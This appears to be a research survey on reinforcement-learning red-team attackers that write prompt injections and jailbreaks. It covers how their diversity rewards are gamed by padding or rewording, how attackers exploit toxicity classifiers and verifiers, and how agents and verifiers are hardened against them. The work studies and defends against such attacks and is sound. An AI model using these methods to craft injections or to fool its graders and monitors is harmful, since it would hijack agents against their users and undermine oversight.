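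Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, showed what happens when an attacker is rewarded for scoring well on such measures. Their attacker, RL-Hammer, writes prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent do something the user never asked for. They trained it with GRPO, first on success alone and then with a diversity reward added. To measure diversity, they tried BLEU, BERTScore (which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings), the embedding distance between whole attacks, and the verdict of a language model, GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the similarity of the resulting attacks on each measure, so a lower number means more variety.

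| Diversity reward | BLEU | BERTScore | Embedding | Model judge | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Model judge | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

In each case the attacker improved on the measure it was rewarded for and still succeeded almost every time. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found the same underlying strategy throughout. The attacker with the BLEU reward changed letter case and swapped words, while the one with the embedding reward put an irrelevant random question before the same core instruction.

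The table shows some of this. The BLEU reward cut word overlap almost to zero, while embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The model judge's reward cut its own similarity score to 0.00, but embedding similarity stayed where it had been without any diversity reward. The judge also gave a near-perfect similarity score of 0.01 to the attacks with irrelevant questions in front, so asking a language model whether attacks differ does not protect against padding. Comparing several measures would have raised suspicion here, but an attacker can score well on two at once. With rewards for both BLEU and embedding distance, Wen and colleagues' attacker scored 0.13 and 0.18 and still succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

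Attackers seem to discover padding easily. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that its attacker also raised its diversity by adding arbitrary text, which the paper addressed by penalizing long attacks. A length penalty removes the padding, but the attacker can still reword its attacks.

Text diversity is also a poor guide to whether attacks work. *OpenRT* (2026), which compares many published attack methods, reports a diversity score of 0.174 for one method that succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time against GPT-5.2, while a method from its high-diversity group succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Some newer attackers treat variety in strategy separately from variety in content. *CoFiBreak* (2026), for instance, has one reward for strategies that the rest of the GRPO group rarely uses and another for the content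 of the conversation.

### Two successful attackers and the agents hardened on them

Wen and colleagues showed that attacks can look different while exploiting the same weakness, but they did not use the attacks to harden a model. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) hardened agents, rather than verifiers, against attacks. They asked whether an attacker that succeeds more often also provides better training data.

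They compared RL-Hammer with PISmith, an attacker from Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*. Yin and colleagues designed it for strong defences, against which nearly every early attack fails. It gives extra weight to the rare successes, and it adds an entropy bonus whenever token entropy falls below a cap. The strength of the bonus is

β(r̄) = β_base + (β_max − β_base) · (τ − r̄) / τ

while the average reward r̄ is below a threshold τ, and just β_base afterwards. So the push towards variety is weakest once the attacker has found something that works. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the same formula for the bonus that failed to widen their attacker's strategies.

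Each task in He and colleagues' study pairs a user goal with an attacker goal. RL-Hammer and PISmith each trained for 250 steps against an unhardened agent, on 560 such pairs from the AgentDyn benchmark. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith compromised 68.75 per cent of the pairs at least once and RL-Hammer 33.39 per cent. On Llama-3.1-8B the figures were much closer, at 27.32 per cent for PISmith and 25.18 per cent for RL-Hammer.

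He and colleagues kept every injection that had worked and used two methods to harden copies of the agents on each collection. Supervised fine-tuning taught the agent to take the same actions with an injection present as it had taken without one. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one. They then tested the agents on 40 task pairs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, with three kinds of attack not used in the hardening. ChatInject is a fixed set of injections that imitate chat formatting. TAP and a genetic search each rewrite an injection until it works, up to about 250 times per task pair.

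The table shows the worst-case success rate, meaning the highest of the three. Its last column belongs to He and colleagues' own attacker, PIPETTE-Red.

| Agent | Hardening method | Hardened on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hardened on PISmith's attacks | Hardened on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
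| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In three of the four settings, PISmith's attacks left the agent weaker than RL-Hammer's did. The order reversed with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B.

With 40 task pairs, each pair is worth 2.5 percentage points. The reversal is therefore a difference of one pair, as is the gap for Llama with reinforcement learning. The only large gap is between 27.5 and 47.5 per cent, or 11 pairs against 19. If those two results came from independent samples, chance would produce a gap that size about one time in ten.

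Caution may also explain part of it, since an agent that gives up more easily is harder to hijack. The Qwen agent hardened by reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks finished 54.64 per cent of ordinary tasks with no injection in them, down from 61.86 before hardening, while the one hardened on PISmith's attacks finished 60.82. On Llama the difference in ordinary tasks went the other way, so caution can't explain all of it.

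PISmith's success rate was twice as high on Qwen3-4B, but this did not consistently lead to greater robustness. The claim that its attacks make worse training data is less certain, because the evidence comes mostly from one setting.

### The strategy dictionary

He and colleagues suspected that PISmith had applied the same few strategies to more and more tasks. Comparing whole injections would not reveal this, because details such as email addresses and account numbers dominate the comparison. So they built a dictionary of strategies from descriptions of how the injections work:

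1. A small language model reads each successful injection and writes one or more records. Each record names a strategy, copies the passage that carries it out, and explains in general terms how that passage diverts the agent.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector. The vectors form the columns of a matrix X.
3. Dictionary learning looks for 32 basic vectors, the columns of D, from which it can rebuild all the explanations. It minimises ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁, where Γ holds the weights for combining the basic vectors. The first term punishes poor rebuilding. The second pushes most weights to zero, so that each explanation uses only a few basic vectors.
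4. For each basic vector, the method finds the records that best rebuild it, and a language model writes a name and description from them. The result is a strategy primitive. The method then merges near-duplicates.

One primitive covers injections where the attacker pretends the current task is finished and then resets the agent's instructions. Another covers injections where the attacker disguises their goal as an ordinary item in the agent's workflow.

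The explainability score of He and colleagues measures how well a dictionary accounts for a new injection. The first language model writes records for the injection, and the method finds the combination of primitives that best rebuilds each explanation. It passes the five most heavily weighted primitives to a larger model, the grader. The grader lists the components of the new strategy and works out what proportion the primitives cover, counting critical components double. It converts this proportion to a mark from 1 to 5, subtracting a point if any critical component is missing, with a minimum of 1. The score is the average of these marks over the records, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

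The scale is steep enough that an injection combining one old trick with one new one counts as wholly new. Suppose an injection has two critical components and the dictionary covers one of them. Coverage of 50 per cent gives a mark of 2, the missing component lowers it to 1, and a mark of 1 rescales to zero.

To test for collapse, He and colleagues divided each attacker's training into periods of 25 steps. At the end of each period, they built a dictionary from all the injections that had worked so far and scored it on the ChatInject attacks. If an attacker kept finding strategies that ChatInject also uses, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stagnated or drifted down after the first two periods. PIPETTE-Red's score later reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

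A falling score is odd, because finding more injections can't undo earlier discoveries. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies dominate the reconstruction error, so the 32 entries in the dictionary may go to variations on the most common ones. If so, the score depends on how often an attacker used each strategy as well as how many strategies it found. It also depends on a grader whose marks nobody has checked against human judgement.

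### Rewarding coverage, and which part of PIPETTE did the work

PIPETTE-Red turns the explainability score into a reward for the attacker:

r_cov = s · (1 − ES(D, d))

Here s is 1 if injection d succeeds and 0 if it fails, and ES(D, d) is the explainability score of d under the current dictionary D. A successful injection earns a reward of 0 if the dictionary fully accounts for it and 1 if the dictionary can't account for it. Multiplying by s keeps the attacker from being rewarded for strange text that doesn't work.

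The method rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, keeping the old records and adding those from injections that scored below 0.5. The attacker could find one new strategy and repeat it forever if the dictionary were fixed, or cycle through old strategies if it held only recent injections.

PIPETTE-Red computes GRPO's advantage separately for success, coverage and a simple format requirement, then trains the attacker on the sum, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. When every injection in a group succeeds, the attacker learns nothing from that group under ordinary GRPO. Under PIPETTE-Red, injections with unfamiliar strategies still get a positive advantage, and those with familiar strategies get a negative one.

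PIPETTE-Red compromised more training pairs than either rival (70.54 per cent on Qwen3-4B and 41.07 per cent on Llama), and hardening on its attacks gave the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings. This fits the coverage explanation, but other differences could also explain it. PIPETTE-Red collected the most injections on both agents, and it worked on 12 task pairs per step, compared with four for the others, so its injections may also have covered more varied tasks. He and colleagues acknowledge both differences. They did not report a run of PIPETTE-Red without the coverage reward, which would be the cleanest check.

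He and colleagues' ablation tests the other half of the system, the defender training they call PIPETTE-Blue. This training teaches the agent to reason through two checks before acting: whether the latest tool output contains instructions, and whether every planned action serves the user's task. It also rewards tokens that are more likely under a prompt to ignore the injection than under a prompt to obey it. On Qwen3-4B, the researchers kept PIPETTE-Red's attacks fixed and added these parts one at a time.

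| Defender training | ChatInject attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 61.86% |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes only | 3.57% | 59.79% |
| With the two checks | 2.38% | 60.82% |
| With the checks and the token reward | 1.43% | 64.95% |

Nearly all of the fall in attack success came from ordinary reinforcement learning on the new attacks. PIPETTE-Blue mainly restored the agent's ability to finish ordinary tasks. However, ChatInject attacks are fixed, and searches that adapt to the agent are harder to resist. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same attacks still left Qwen3-4B with a worst-case attack success rate of 20 per cent. He and colleagues didn't apply PIPETTE-Blue to RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks, so nobody knows how much it would have made up for a narrower collection of attacks.

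The complete system did well against adaptive searches. The genetic search succeeded on 17.5 per cent of task pairs against unhardened Llama and 2.5 per cent after hardening with PIPETTE. The rate fell from 70 to 5 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5 to 10 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. He and colleagues caution that a bigger search budget, or an attacker larger than their 4-billion-parameter one, might succeed more often.

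The dictionary records exploits as a language model describes them, so it can't show whether two exploits depend on the same weakness. For example, an attack that pretends the task is finished and one that poses as a workflow item might both succeed because the agent gives too much authority to text it reads from tools. In that case, hardening the agent against one attack might also stop the other.

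### Patching one cluster at a time

The direct way to find out whether two exploits share a weakness is to fix the verifier against one and see whether the other still works. For a verifier of maths solutions, the test would run as follows:

1. Sort the attacks into clusters, by strategy description or any other sensible rule, and set aside part of each cluster for testing.
2. Measure how often the original verifier accepts the test attacks in each cluster, and how often it accepts correct solutions.
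3. Make a copy of the verifier and harden it on cluster A alone, mixed with correct solutions. Stop as soon as it rejects nearly all of A's test attacks.
4. Measure the copy on every cluster and on the correct solutions.
5. Return to the original verifier and repeat with cluster B, then C, and so on.

Here is an invented case with three clusters, which have nothing to do with the five lettered weaknesses of the earlier example.

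| Cluster | Accepted by the original verifier | Accepted by the copy hardened on A | Fall, as a share of the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 3% | 94% |
| B | 48% | 6% | 88% |
| C | 45% | 44% | 2% |

Hardening a copy of the verifier on A stopped B almost as completely as it stopped A, although the copy never trained on B. The simplest explanation is that A and B exploit the same weakness. C succeeded almost as often as before, so it exploits a different one. With 200 test attacks per cluster, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so C's one-point drop is within the noise and B's 42-point drop is far outside it.

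The result changes the diversity figures. If each of the three clusters contains a third of the attacks, the effective number of families is 3. Merging A and B changes the shares to two-thirds and one-third, which lowers the effective number to 1.8.

Running the test in both directions matters because transfer can be stronger one way than the other. Suppose that hardening on A stops B, but hardening on B only lowers A's success rate from 50 to 30 per cent. A may exploit B's weakness and a second one, which would stay open if a developer dropped A from the training mix as a duplicate. A partial fall can also mean that a cluster mixes attacks on different weaknesses. If B's success rate drops from 48 to 25 per cent and the surviving attacks all have something in common, B probably needs splitting in two.

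### Published relatives of the test

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the question of whether making a model more robust to one category of jailbreak also makes it more robust to the others. The closest published experiments train detectors to flag attacks rather than hardening the model being attacked.

*BASIS* (2026) trained six probes, small classifiers that read Qwen3-8B's attention, each to recognise a different type of prompt injection against the model. When tested on all six types, every probe ranked all attacks above all clean text, even for types it had never seen. By the logic of the patch test, the six types count as one strategy. But the probes may have detected a single sign that an injection is present, and the model could still have several separate reasons for obeying injections.

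*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) found patchier transfer in image classifiers. It trained a detector on one type of altered image at a time and tested it on eight. A detector trained on FGSM averaged 99.8 per cent accuracy on other gradient-based types. On TIPIM, which differs more from FGSM, it scored only 84.39 on macro-F1, a measure that weights each class equally, while a detector trained on TIFGSM scored 98.12. A table of all pairs shows these differences, which a single average over unseen attacks would hide.

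Software testers have dealt with this problem the longest. Fuzzing tools run a program on altered inputs until it crashes, and one bug can cause thousands of crashes that look different. The patch test borrows a rule from *FuzzerAid* (2022) that if a single minimal patch stops two inputs from crashing a program, the same bug caused both crashes.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) shows how badly surface measures can overcount bugs. In one program, 57,044 crashing inputs each looked unique when compared by the parts of the code they ran. Comparing them by the function calls in progress at the crash gave 595 distinct groups. When the researchers traced the inputs to the code changes that stopped them crashing, they found nine bugs, so the first measure had overcounted by a factor of more than 6,000 and the second by a factor of 66. For four inputs, however, the researchers could not see why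 the code change should have fixed the crash.

Fine-tuning a verifier is much further from a minimal patch than changing a few lines of code is. It adjusts many weights at once, so an attack can stop working for reasons that have little to do with the cluster being fixed.

There are hints that some verifiers' failures share a cause. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), punctuation-only answers fooled GPT-4o as a judge up to 35 per cent of the time, while hardened reward models accepted almost none of ten kinds of trivial answer. Hardening may have fixed one weakness behind all ten kinds, or ten separate weaknesses. Distinguishing these explanations would require hardening a model against one kind at a time and checking whether it also rejects the others.

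### What the test costs

With 20 clusters, the full test takes 20 short hardening runs. At 200 test attacks per cluster, the hardened copies must also give 80,000 verdicts on attacks, plus those on correct solutions. Repeating every run with three random seeds triples these numbers. The test still takes little compute compared with training an attacker, because the attacks already exist and a verifier usually judges each one in a single pass. It also doesn't require anyone to work out by hand why each attack succeeds. In fuzzing, the equivalent work of tracing every crash to its bug is so slow that *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) counts crash fingerprints instead.

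A version that needs fewer runs patches the original verifier against the most successful cluster and groups that cluster with any others that stop working. It then repeats this with the strongest remaining cluster, starting again from the original verifier. With 20 clusters and five weaknesses, this might take about five runs. However, it never tests transfer in the reverse direction, so it would miss cases where patching against one cluster stops another but not vice versa.

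A shortage of attacks may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Each cluster needs enough examples for both training and testing, and a collapsed attacker produces very few examples of its rarer exploits. It makes sense to collect these early in training, before they become too small a share of its attacks.

### When a fall in success means something else

The copy may simply have become stricter. A verifier that rejects everything brings every cluster's success rate to zero, which could be misread as evidence that all the exploits share one weakness. He and colleagues' results contain a milder example. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama's worst-case rate was 15 per cent, but it finished only 15.46 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 40.21 per cent.

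If the verifier returns a score, adjusting its threshold can correct for a change in strictness. Suppose the original accepted 90 per cent of correct solutions and the copy accepts 70. The tester can lower the copy's threshold until it accepts 90 per cent again, then measure the clusters. If B stays near 6 per cent, it is reasonable to conclude that the weakness is shared. If B returns to 40, most of its fall came from the copy being stricter. In the invented case, C is already evidence against general strictness, because a stricter verifier should have rejected more of C too.

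A copy can also become too strict about only some kinds of solution. One hardened on unit errors might learn to reject any solution that mentions hours and minutes, which would stop A and B but not C. The correct solutions should therefore include many that resemble the attacks in each cluster, such as ones that convert hours to minutes properly.

Similar wording can make two clusters appear to share a weakness. If attacks in A and B tend to open with the same phrase, the copy may learn to reject that phrase, and both clusters will stop working even though the copy still doesn't check units. Conversely, the copy may memorise the wording of A. Attacks in B then still work because they are worded differently, and the developer counts one weakness as two. To guard against both mistakes, another model can reword the test attacks while keeping the error in each. If the reworded attacks from A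 still get through, the copy hasn't fixed A's weakness, and its results for B mean little.

The amount of training also affects the answer. A brief run may leave the exploit working, as Tava's light hardening did. A long run can change the verifier's behaviour on everything, and may also make it stop performing some checks, so that some clusters succeed more often than before. Using the least training that blocks reworded attacks from A, and repeating with different seeds, keeps the patch as close to minimal as fine-tuning allows.

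Finally, B's existing attacks were suited to the original verifier, so they may fail against the copy even when a slightly different version of the same exploit would succeed. When a decision depends on the result, such as whether to drop a cluster from hardening, the developer should train the sneaky prover further on B's exploit against the copy. This step takes the most compute. For agents, He and colleagues calculated that running both adaptive searches on all 420 of their AgentDojo task pairs could take 209,160 attempts for each hardened model, so they used only 40 pairs. A developer testing a verifier would likewise do best to save this step for the few pairs of clusters that would do the most harm if wrongly merged.

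## Rewarding the attacker for novelty

An attacker rewarded only for success has nothing to gain from a second exploit once it has a reliable one. Researchers have therefore rewarded attackers for differing from their own past attacks and for behaving more randomly. They have also trained attackers to produce each attack with probability proportional to its reward, rather than always favoring the highest-reward attack. One newer method keeps the plain reward for success but retrains the target until the old exploit stops earning it. Most experiments attack chat models, and none hardened a verifier. Most of the experiments that include hardening teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

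### Paying for distance from past attacks

In research on exploration, a learning system earns extra reward for reaching situations it has not met before. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, applied this to red teaming. Their attacker π writes a prompt x, the target chat model replies with y, and training maximises the average of

R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E · log π(x) + λ₁ · B_words(x) + λ₂ · B_meaning(x)

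R(y) is a classifier's estimate of how toxic the reply is, so it pays for success. The KL term charges the attacker for drifting away from an ordinary language model, π_ref, which keeps the prompts readable. The next term is the entropy bonus. It is large when the attacker was unlikely to write x, so it pays for randomness. The last two terms are novelty rewards:

B_words(x) = −Σₙ SelfBLEU(x, n)

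B_meaning(x) = −Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′)), summed over all earlier attacks x′

B_words pays for not reusing sequences of n words from earlier attacks. B_meaning pays for having an embedding φ(x) unlike theirs.

An attacker can have high entropy and still draw from the same few hundred prompts for the rest of training, because entropy depends only on its current probabilities. The novelty terms depend on everything the attacker has written so far, and they give an attack less reward the more often it is repeated.

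Developers can also add randomness without changing the reward by raising the sampling temperature T. If sᵢ is the model's score for token i, the model picks that token with probability proportional to exp(sᵢ / T). Two tokens with odds of 9 to 1 at T = 1 have odds of 3 to 1 at T = 2.

Hong and colleagues used a small attacker, a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters. The novelty rewards made its attacks more varied. The attacks succeeded about as often as before against plain GPT-2, and more often against two models tuned to follow instructions. The entropy bonus alone slightly raised embedding diversity but didn't reduce word overlap. Raising the sampling temperature T from 0.7 to 2.0 also made the attacks more varied, but much less than the novelty rewards did. A larger β made them more varied but less successful. Hong and colleagues didn't harden a model on the attacks, so the experiment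 doesn't show whether this kind of variety helps protect a model.

### Varied goals first, then reinforcement learning

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI moved part of the job of being varied out of the attacker. In the two-step method of *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, a language model first writes a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no criterion for judging the target's reply. The attacker then learns to reach whichever goal it receives. Its reward is a product:

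R = R_success × R_example × R_style × R_length

R_success pays for getting the target to misbehave. R_example pays for staying close to a sample attack for that goal, and the samples vary because the goals do. R_length reduces the reward for long attacks. R_style applies because the attacker writes several attacks in a row on the same goal, and it pays for changing tactics between them:

R_style = 1 − max cos(φ_style(x), φ_style(x′)), over the earlier attacks x′ in the sequence

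To get φ_style, the method takes an attack's embedding and removes the directions that the goals span, so two attacks that ask for different harmful content in the same manner count as alike. R_style uses the maximum over the history, so an exact repeat earns no reward. Hong and colleagues' B_meaning sums over the whole history, so an exact repeat hardly lowers it when the history is long and varied.

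Beutel and colleagues tested the method with attackers the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. Both diversity columns give average distances between embeddings.

| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Goals, one attack at a time | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
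| Goals, several attacks in a row, R_style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The curiosity figure is unreliable because the method's success rate varied by 42 points between runs. Its attacks also looked fairly similar to a human reader. Beutel and colleagues' own method had a problem too. They multiplied the main reward terms so that the attacker could not neglect any of them, but in this test one of those terms, R_success, was the average of a general moderation classifier's score and the goal's own criterion. The attacker mostly learned to satisfy the classifier. By the criterion alone, the version that made one attack at a time succeeded 15 per cent of the time, and the versions that made several attacks in a row succeeded 3 per cent of the time. Beutel and colleagues did not report hardening a model on the attacks either.

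Later attackers kept the novelty reward but changed when it applies or what it compares. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) starts with a warm-up stage that rewards attacks only for staying on topic and differing from other attacks, because rewarding success from the start tends to trap the attacker in a local optimum. *TROJail* (2025), which attacks over several turns of conversation, added a reward based on Self-BLEU and embedding similarity and produced more diverse attacks at a comparable success rate. The strategy rewards in *CoFiBreak* and in the work of He and colleagues follow the same approach.

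### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model trained to produce each possible output with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained attackers this way. Their reward for a prompt x is

R(x) = exp((1/β) · average of log p(toxic | x, y)) · π_ref(x)^(1/γ)

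The first factor pays for success and the second for natural language. The constants β and γ are reward temperatures, which set how sharply the reward favours the best attacks. Training minimises the trajectory-balance loss,

L(x) = (log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

where Z is a learned estimate of the total reward of all possible prompts. The loss is zero when π(x) = R(x) / Z.

The five invented exploits show how this resists collapse. If each exploit's reward is its success rate, Z = 1.6. When an attacker uses A 80 per cent of the time, Z · π / R = 1.6 × 0.8 / 0.6, or about 2.1. This is above 1, so the update makes A rarer even though it works. If D's share is 2 per cent, the ratio is 0.16, and the update makes D more common. The shares settle at 37.5, 25, 18.8, 12.5 and 6.3 per cent. The success-only attacker had the same mix after one round, but went on to use almost nothing but A. Lowering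 β undoes the benefit, because the shares become proportional to the success rate raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.2, A's share is 85.7 per cent, the same as for the success-only attacker after five rounds.

A drawback of applying this to exploits is that the network samples texts in proportion to reward, so an exploit with a thousand natural wordings appears in far more of the attacks than an equally effective one with ten.

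The flow network's objective is close to the usual one of maximising success minus a KL penalty. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker that did this perfectly would write x with probability proportional to π_ref(x) · exp(success / β), and the flow network is trained to match almost the same distribution. Its practical advantage is that it can learn from stored attacks as well as new ones, so it doesn't forget an exploit it has nearly stopped using.

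Against Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model with safety training, Lee and colleagues' flow network attacker succeeded only 11.57 per cent of the time. They then fine-tuned the attacker from its original weights on all the good attacks collected during training, counting each equally. This smoothing step took under 5 per cent of the training time and raised success to 85.16 per cent. The resulting attacks also worked on ten other chat models, with success rates from 23 to 77 per cent. An attacker rewarded only for success reached 98.45 per cent on Gemma, but its prompts were nearly identical and failed completely on nine of the ten other models.

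Lee and colleagues also hardened a separate copy of Gemma on 1,024 attacks from each method. The copy hardened on the smoothed flow network's attacks was the most robust to the other trained attackers, and none of the other copies could withstand the flow network's attacks.

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, blamed the remaining collapse partly on Z, which is hard to estimate over so many possible texts. They compare two attacks at a time, so that Z cancels:

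L(x₁, x₂) = [log(π(x₁) / π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁) / R(x₂))]²

This method rewards the attacker for getting the ratio between two attacks right, and it has the same optimum. It also ignores pairs whose rewards differ too little to distinguish from noise. Out of 1,024 attacks, the method's formed 134 distinct clusters, compared with about 18 for the older flow network, 4 for curiosity rewards and 3 for success alone. The next table gives success rates against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model before and after hardening.

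| Attacker | No hardening | Hardened on the older flow network's attacks | Hardened on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only (PPO) | 91.70% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| Curiosity rewards | 36.75% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Older flow network | 93.75% | 4.69% | 0.03% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55% | 22.53% | 0.75% |

In the last two rows, hardening on the more varied attacks stopped the less varied ones, but the reverse worked only partly. This asymmetry is better evidence than the cluster count, which depends on embeddings. Still, the attackers began from similar training data, and the attacks printed in this line of work are mostly direct harmful requests rather than tricks, so they vary largely in what the attacker asks for. The nearest equivalent in a verifier would be a variety of problems, which is easy to get with a single exploit.

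### Retraining the target so that old exploits stop paying

Yun and colleagues found that flow-network attackers, too, kept to the easiest kinds of harmful request. Their remedy changes the target during the search:

1. Train the attacker against the current target and store every attack that works.
2. Fine-tune the target to refuse the stored attacks.
3. Reset the attacker to its starting weights and empty its short-term store of attacks.
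4. Repeat, five rounds by default, then harden the target on attacks pooled from every round.

In round k the attacker's reward is r_k(x) = p(toxic | x, target after k − 1 updates), so it is rewarded for whatever still works. In the example with five invented exploits, if each update blocks exactly one exploit, even a success-only attacker that collapses every time would find A in the first round, B in the second, and so on through E in the fifth, and the pool would then hold all five.

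The table shows the average share of attacks that four small chat models blocked after being hardened on each method's attacks. The test attacks came from all the methods, including the one used for hardening.

| Attacks used for hardening | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 39.59% |
| Success only (REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method) | 81.48% |
| Curiosity rewards (PPO) | 82.86% |
| Flow network | 91.00% |
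| Flow network with Active Attacks | 99.71% |

The gap between the second and third rows is smaller than the spread between runs, so novelty rewards added almost no protection here, though the two attackers also used different algorithms. Changing the target helped much more. The full method's attacks succeeded 31.28 per cent of the time against a model hardened on the ordinary flow network's attacks. The ordinary flow network's attacks succeeded only 0.07 per cent of the time against a model hardened on the full method's attacks. Attacks collected against the smallest model also hardened nine larger ones, which then blocked between 97 and 99 per cent of attacks. The periodic retraining added 78 minutes to a run of 22 and a half hours.

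Yun and colleagues used six standard benchmarks to check that hardening hadn't damaged general ability, but those benchmarks aren't designed to catch needless refusals. They also showed that the older methods had looked diverse because embedding distances between the attacks were high, even though most attacks fell into a few categories of harm. They therefore also measured distance between category labels, which again captures the subject of an attack but little about the exploit.

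Just retraining the target may not be enough to keep the attacks diverse. The attacks from Tava's co-trained attacker still became less varied, but the target was only lightly retrained and the attacker was never reset.

### What goes wrong, and how it looks in the logs

An attacker can raise its novelty reward by padding or rewording its attacks instead of finding new exploits. With padding, the novelty reward and the average attack length rise together. Beutel and colleagues' R_length does not reduce the reward for short attacks, and it cuts the reward for very long ones by at most half because a reward near zero hurts training. Rewording is harder to detect because attack length and success rate stay level. Its sign is a rising novelty reward while each exploit's share of the attacks stays flat. It is therefore worth keeping at least one measure of diversity out of the reward, since a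 measure the attacker trains on is no longer independent evidence.

When the novelty bonus outweighs the reward for success, the attacker produces varied attacks that fail. In Lee and colleagues' run with curiosity rewards against Llama-2-7b-chat, the attacks had an average embedding distance of 0.85 and a success rate of zero. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the reward weights need tuning for each model or task.

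A classifier may give nonsense a middling score, around 0.2 to 0.3 in Kwon and colleagues' case, and an attacker that finds nothing better settles there. When this happens, rewards in the logs cluster at a middling value while the text becomes very unlikely under a reference model. Without a control on fluency, neither Kwon and colleagues' paired loss nor the older loss found any successful attacks. Multiplying the reward by the reference likelihood, as Lee and colleagues do, brought the older loss up to 14 distinct attacks. Kwon and colleagues found 67 by giving zero reward only when the few least likely tokens in an attack fell below a threshold. Tava instead had a rule to stop a run if more than 20 per cent of attacks were invalid in three consecutive batches.

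Hong and colleagues counted 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, but the attacker seems to have found faults in the toxicity classifier. Some of the replies they print are just confused. One denies that college football is a real activity, and the classifier scored it 51 per cent toxic. Another tells the user that it can't become a doctor because it is a language model, and it scored 94 per cent. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of rewards against the same model but scored replies with a different classifier, Llama Guard, and found no successful prompts. If an attacker's success rate drops sharply when a second grader that played no part in training scores the same attacks, the attacker has probably exploited the first grader.

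An entropy bonus like PISmith's shrinks as the attacker's success rate rises. In the logs, the weight of the bonus falls to its minimum, and then the share of the most common opening or exploit rises. Tying the bonus to the measured share of the most common exploit would avoid this, because the bonus would grow as the attacks became less varied.

### Adapting the rewards to a sneaky prover

A sneaky prover's solution must be wrong and must convince the verifier, and a carelessly added bonus weakens both requirements. Let w be 1 if the solution z to problem x is wrong and 0 if it is right, let v be the verifier's score, and let N be its novelty on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest combination, w · v + λN, pays for correct solutions and for unconvincing ones as long as they are new. A safer version is

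r(x, z) = w · v · (1 + λN)

which pays for novelty only in wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. The price is a larger λ. With the invented success rates as average scores, D (20 per cent) as a brand-new exploit and A (60 per cent) as a stale one, the sum makes D worth as much as A at λ = 0.4, while the product needs λ = 2. [The cost of this in attack strength is a separate question.]

The novelty term N should depend only on the error in a solution. A language model could extract the first wrong step and describe it in general terms, and N would be the distance from that description to the nearest one among past successes. Removing the embedding directions that separate one problem from another, as Beutel and colleagues did for goals, would stop a change of problem from counting as a new error.

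Bonuses can also recreate the "tell" from the OpenAI experiment. If only the sneaky role is rewarded for unusual solutions, its style may drift away from the helpful role's, and the verifier can learn to reject whatever looks unusual. Restricting N to the error itself reduces that risk, and training a small classifier to distinguish the roles would show whether a tell remains.

For a flow-network prover, the reward would be (w · v + ε)^(1/β), where a tiny ε keeps the reward above zero because the loss takes its logarithm. The total Z now differs from problem to problem, which makes it harder to learn. Kwon and colleagues' paired loss avoids having to learn Z if both solutions in a pair answer the same problem. Their fluency threshold also suits long solutions better than a reference likelihood, which shrinks with every extra token.

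A sneaky prover must not be able to exploit the answer key used to grade it. If the grading software marks 1/2 wrong because the key lists 0.5, the prover can earn full reward for correct work in an odd format, and hardening would then teach the verifier to reject that work. A stronger model or a person should recheck a sample of the prover's successes, starting with any answer format that suddenly becomes common.

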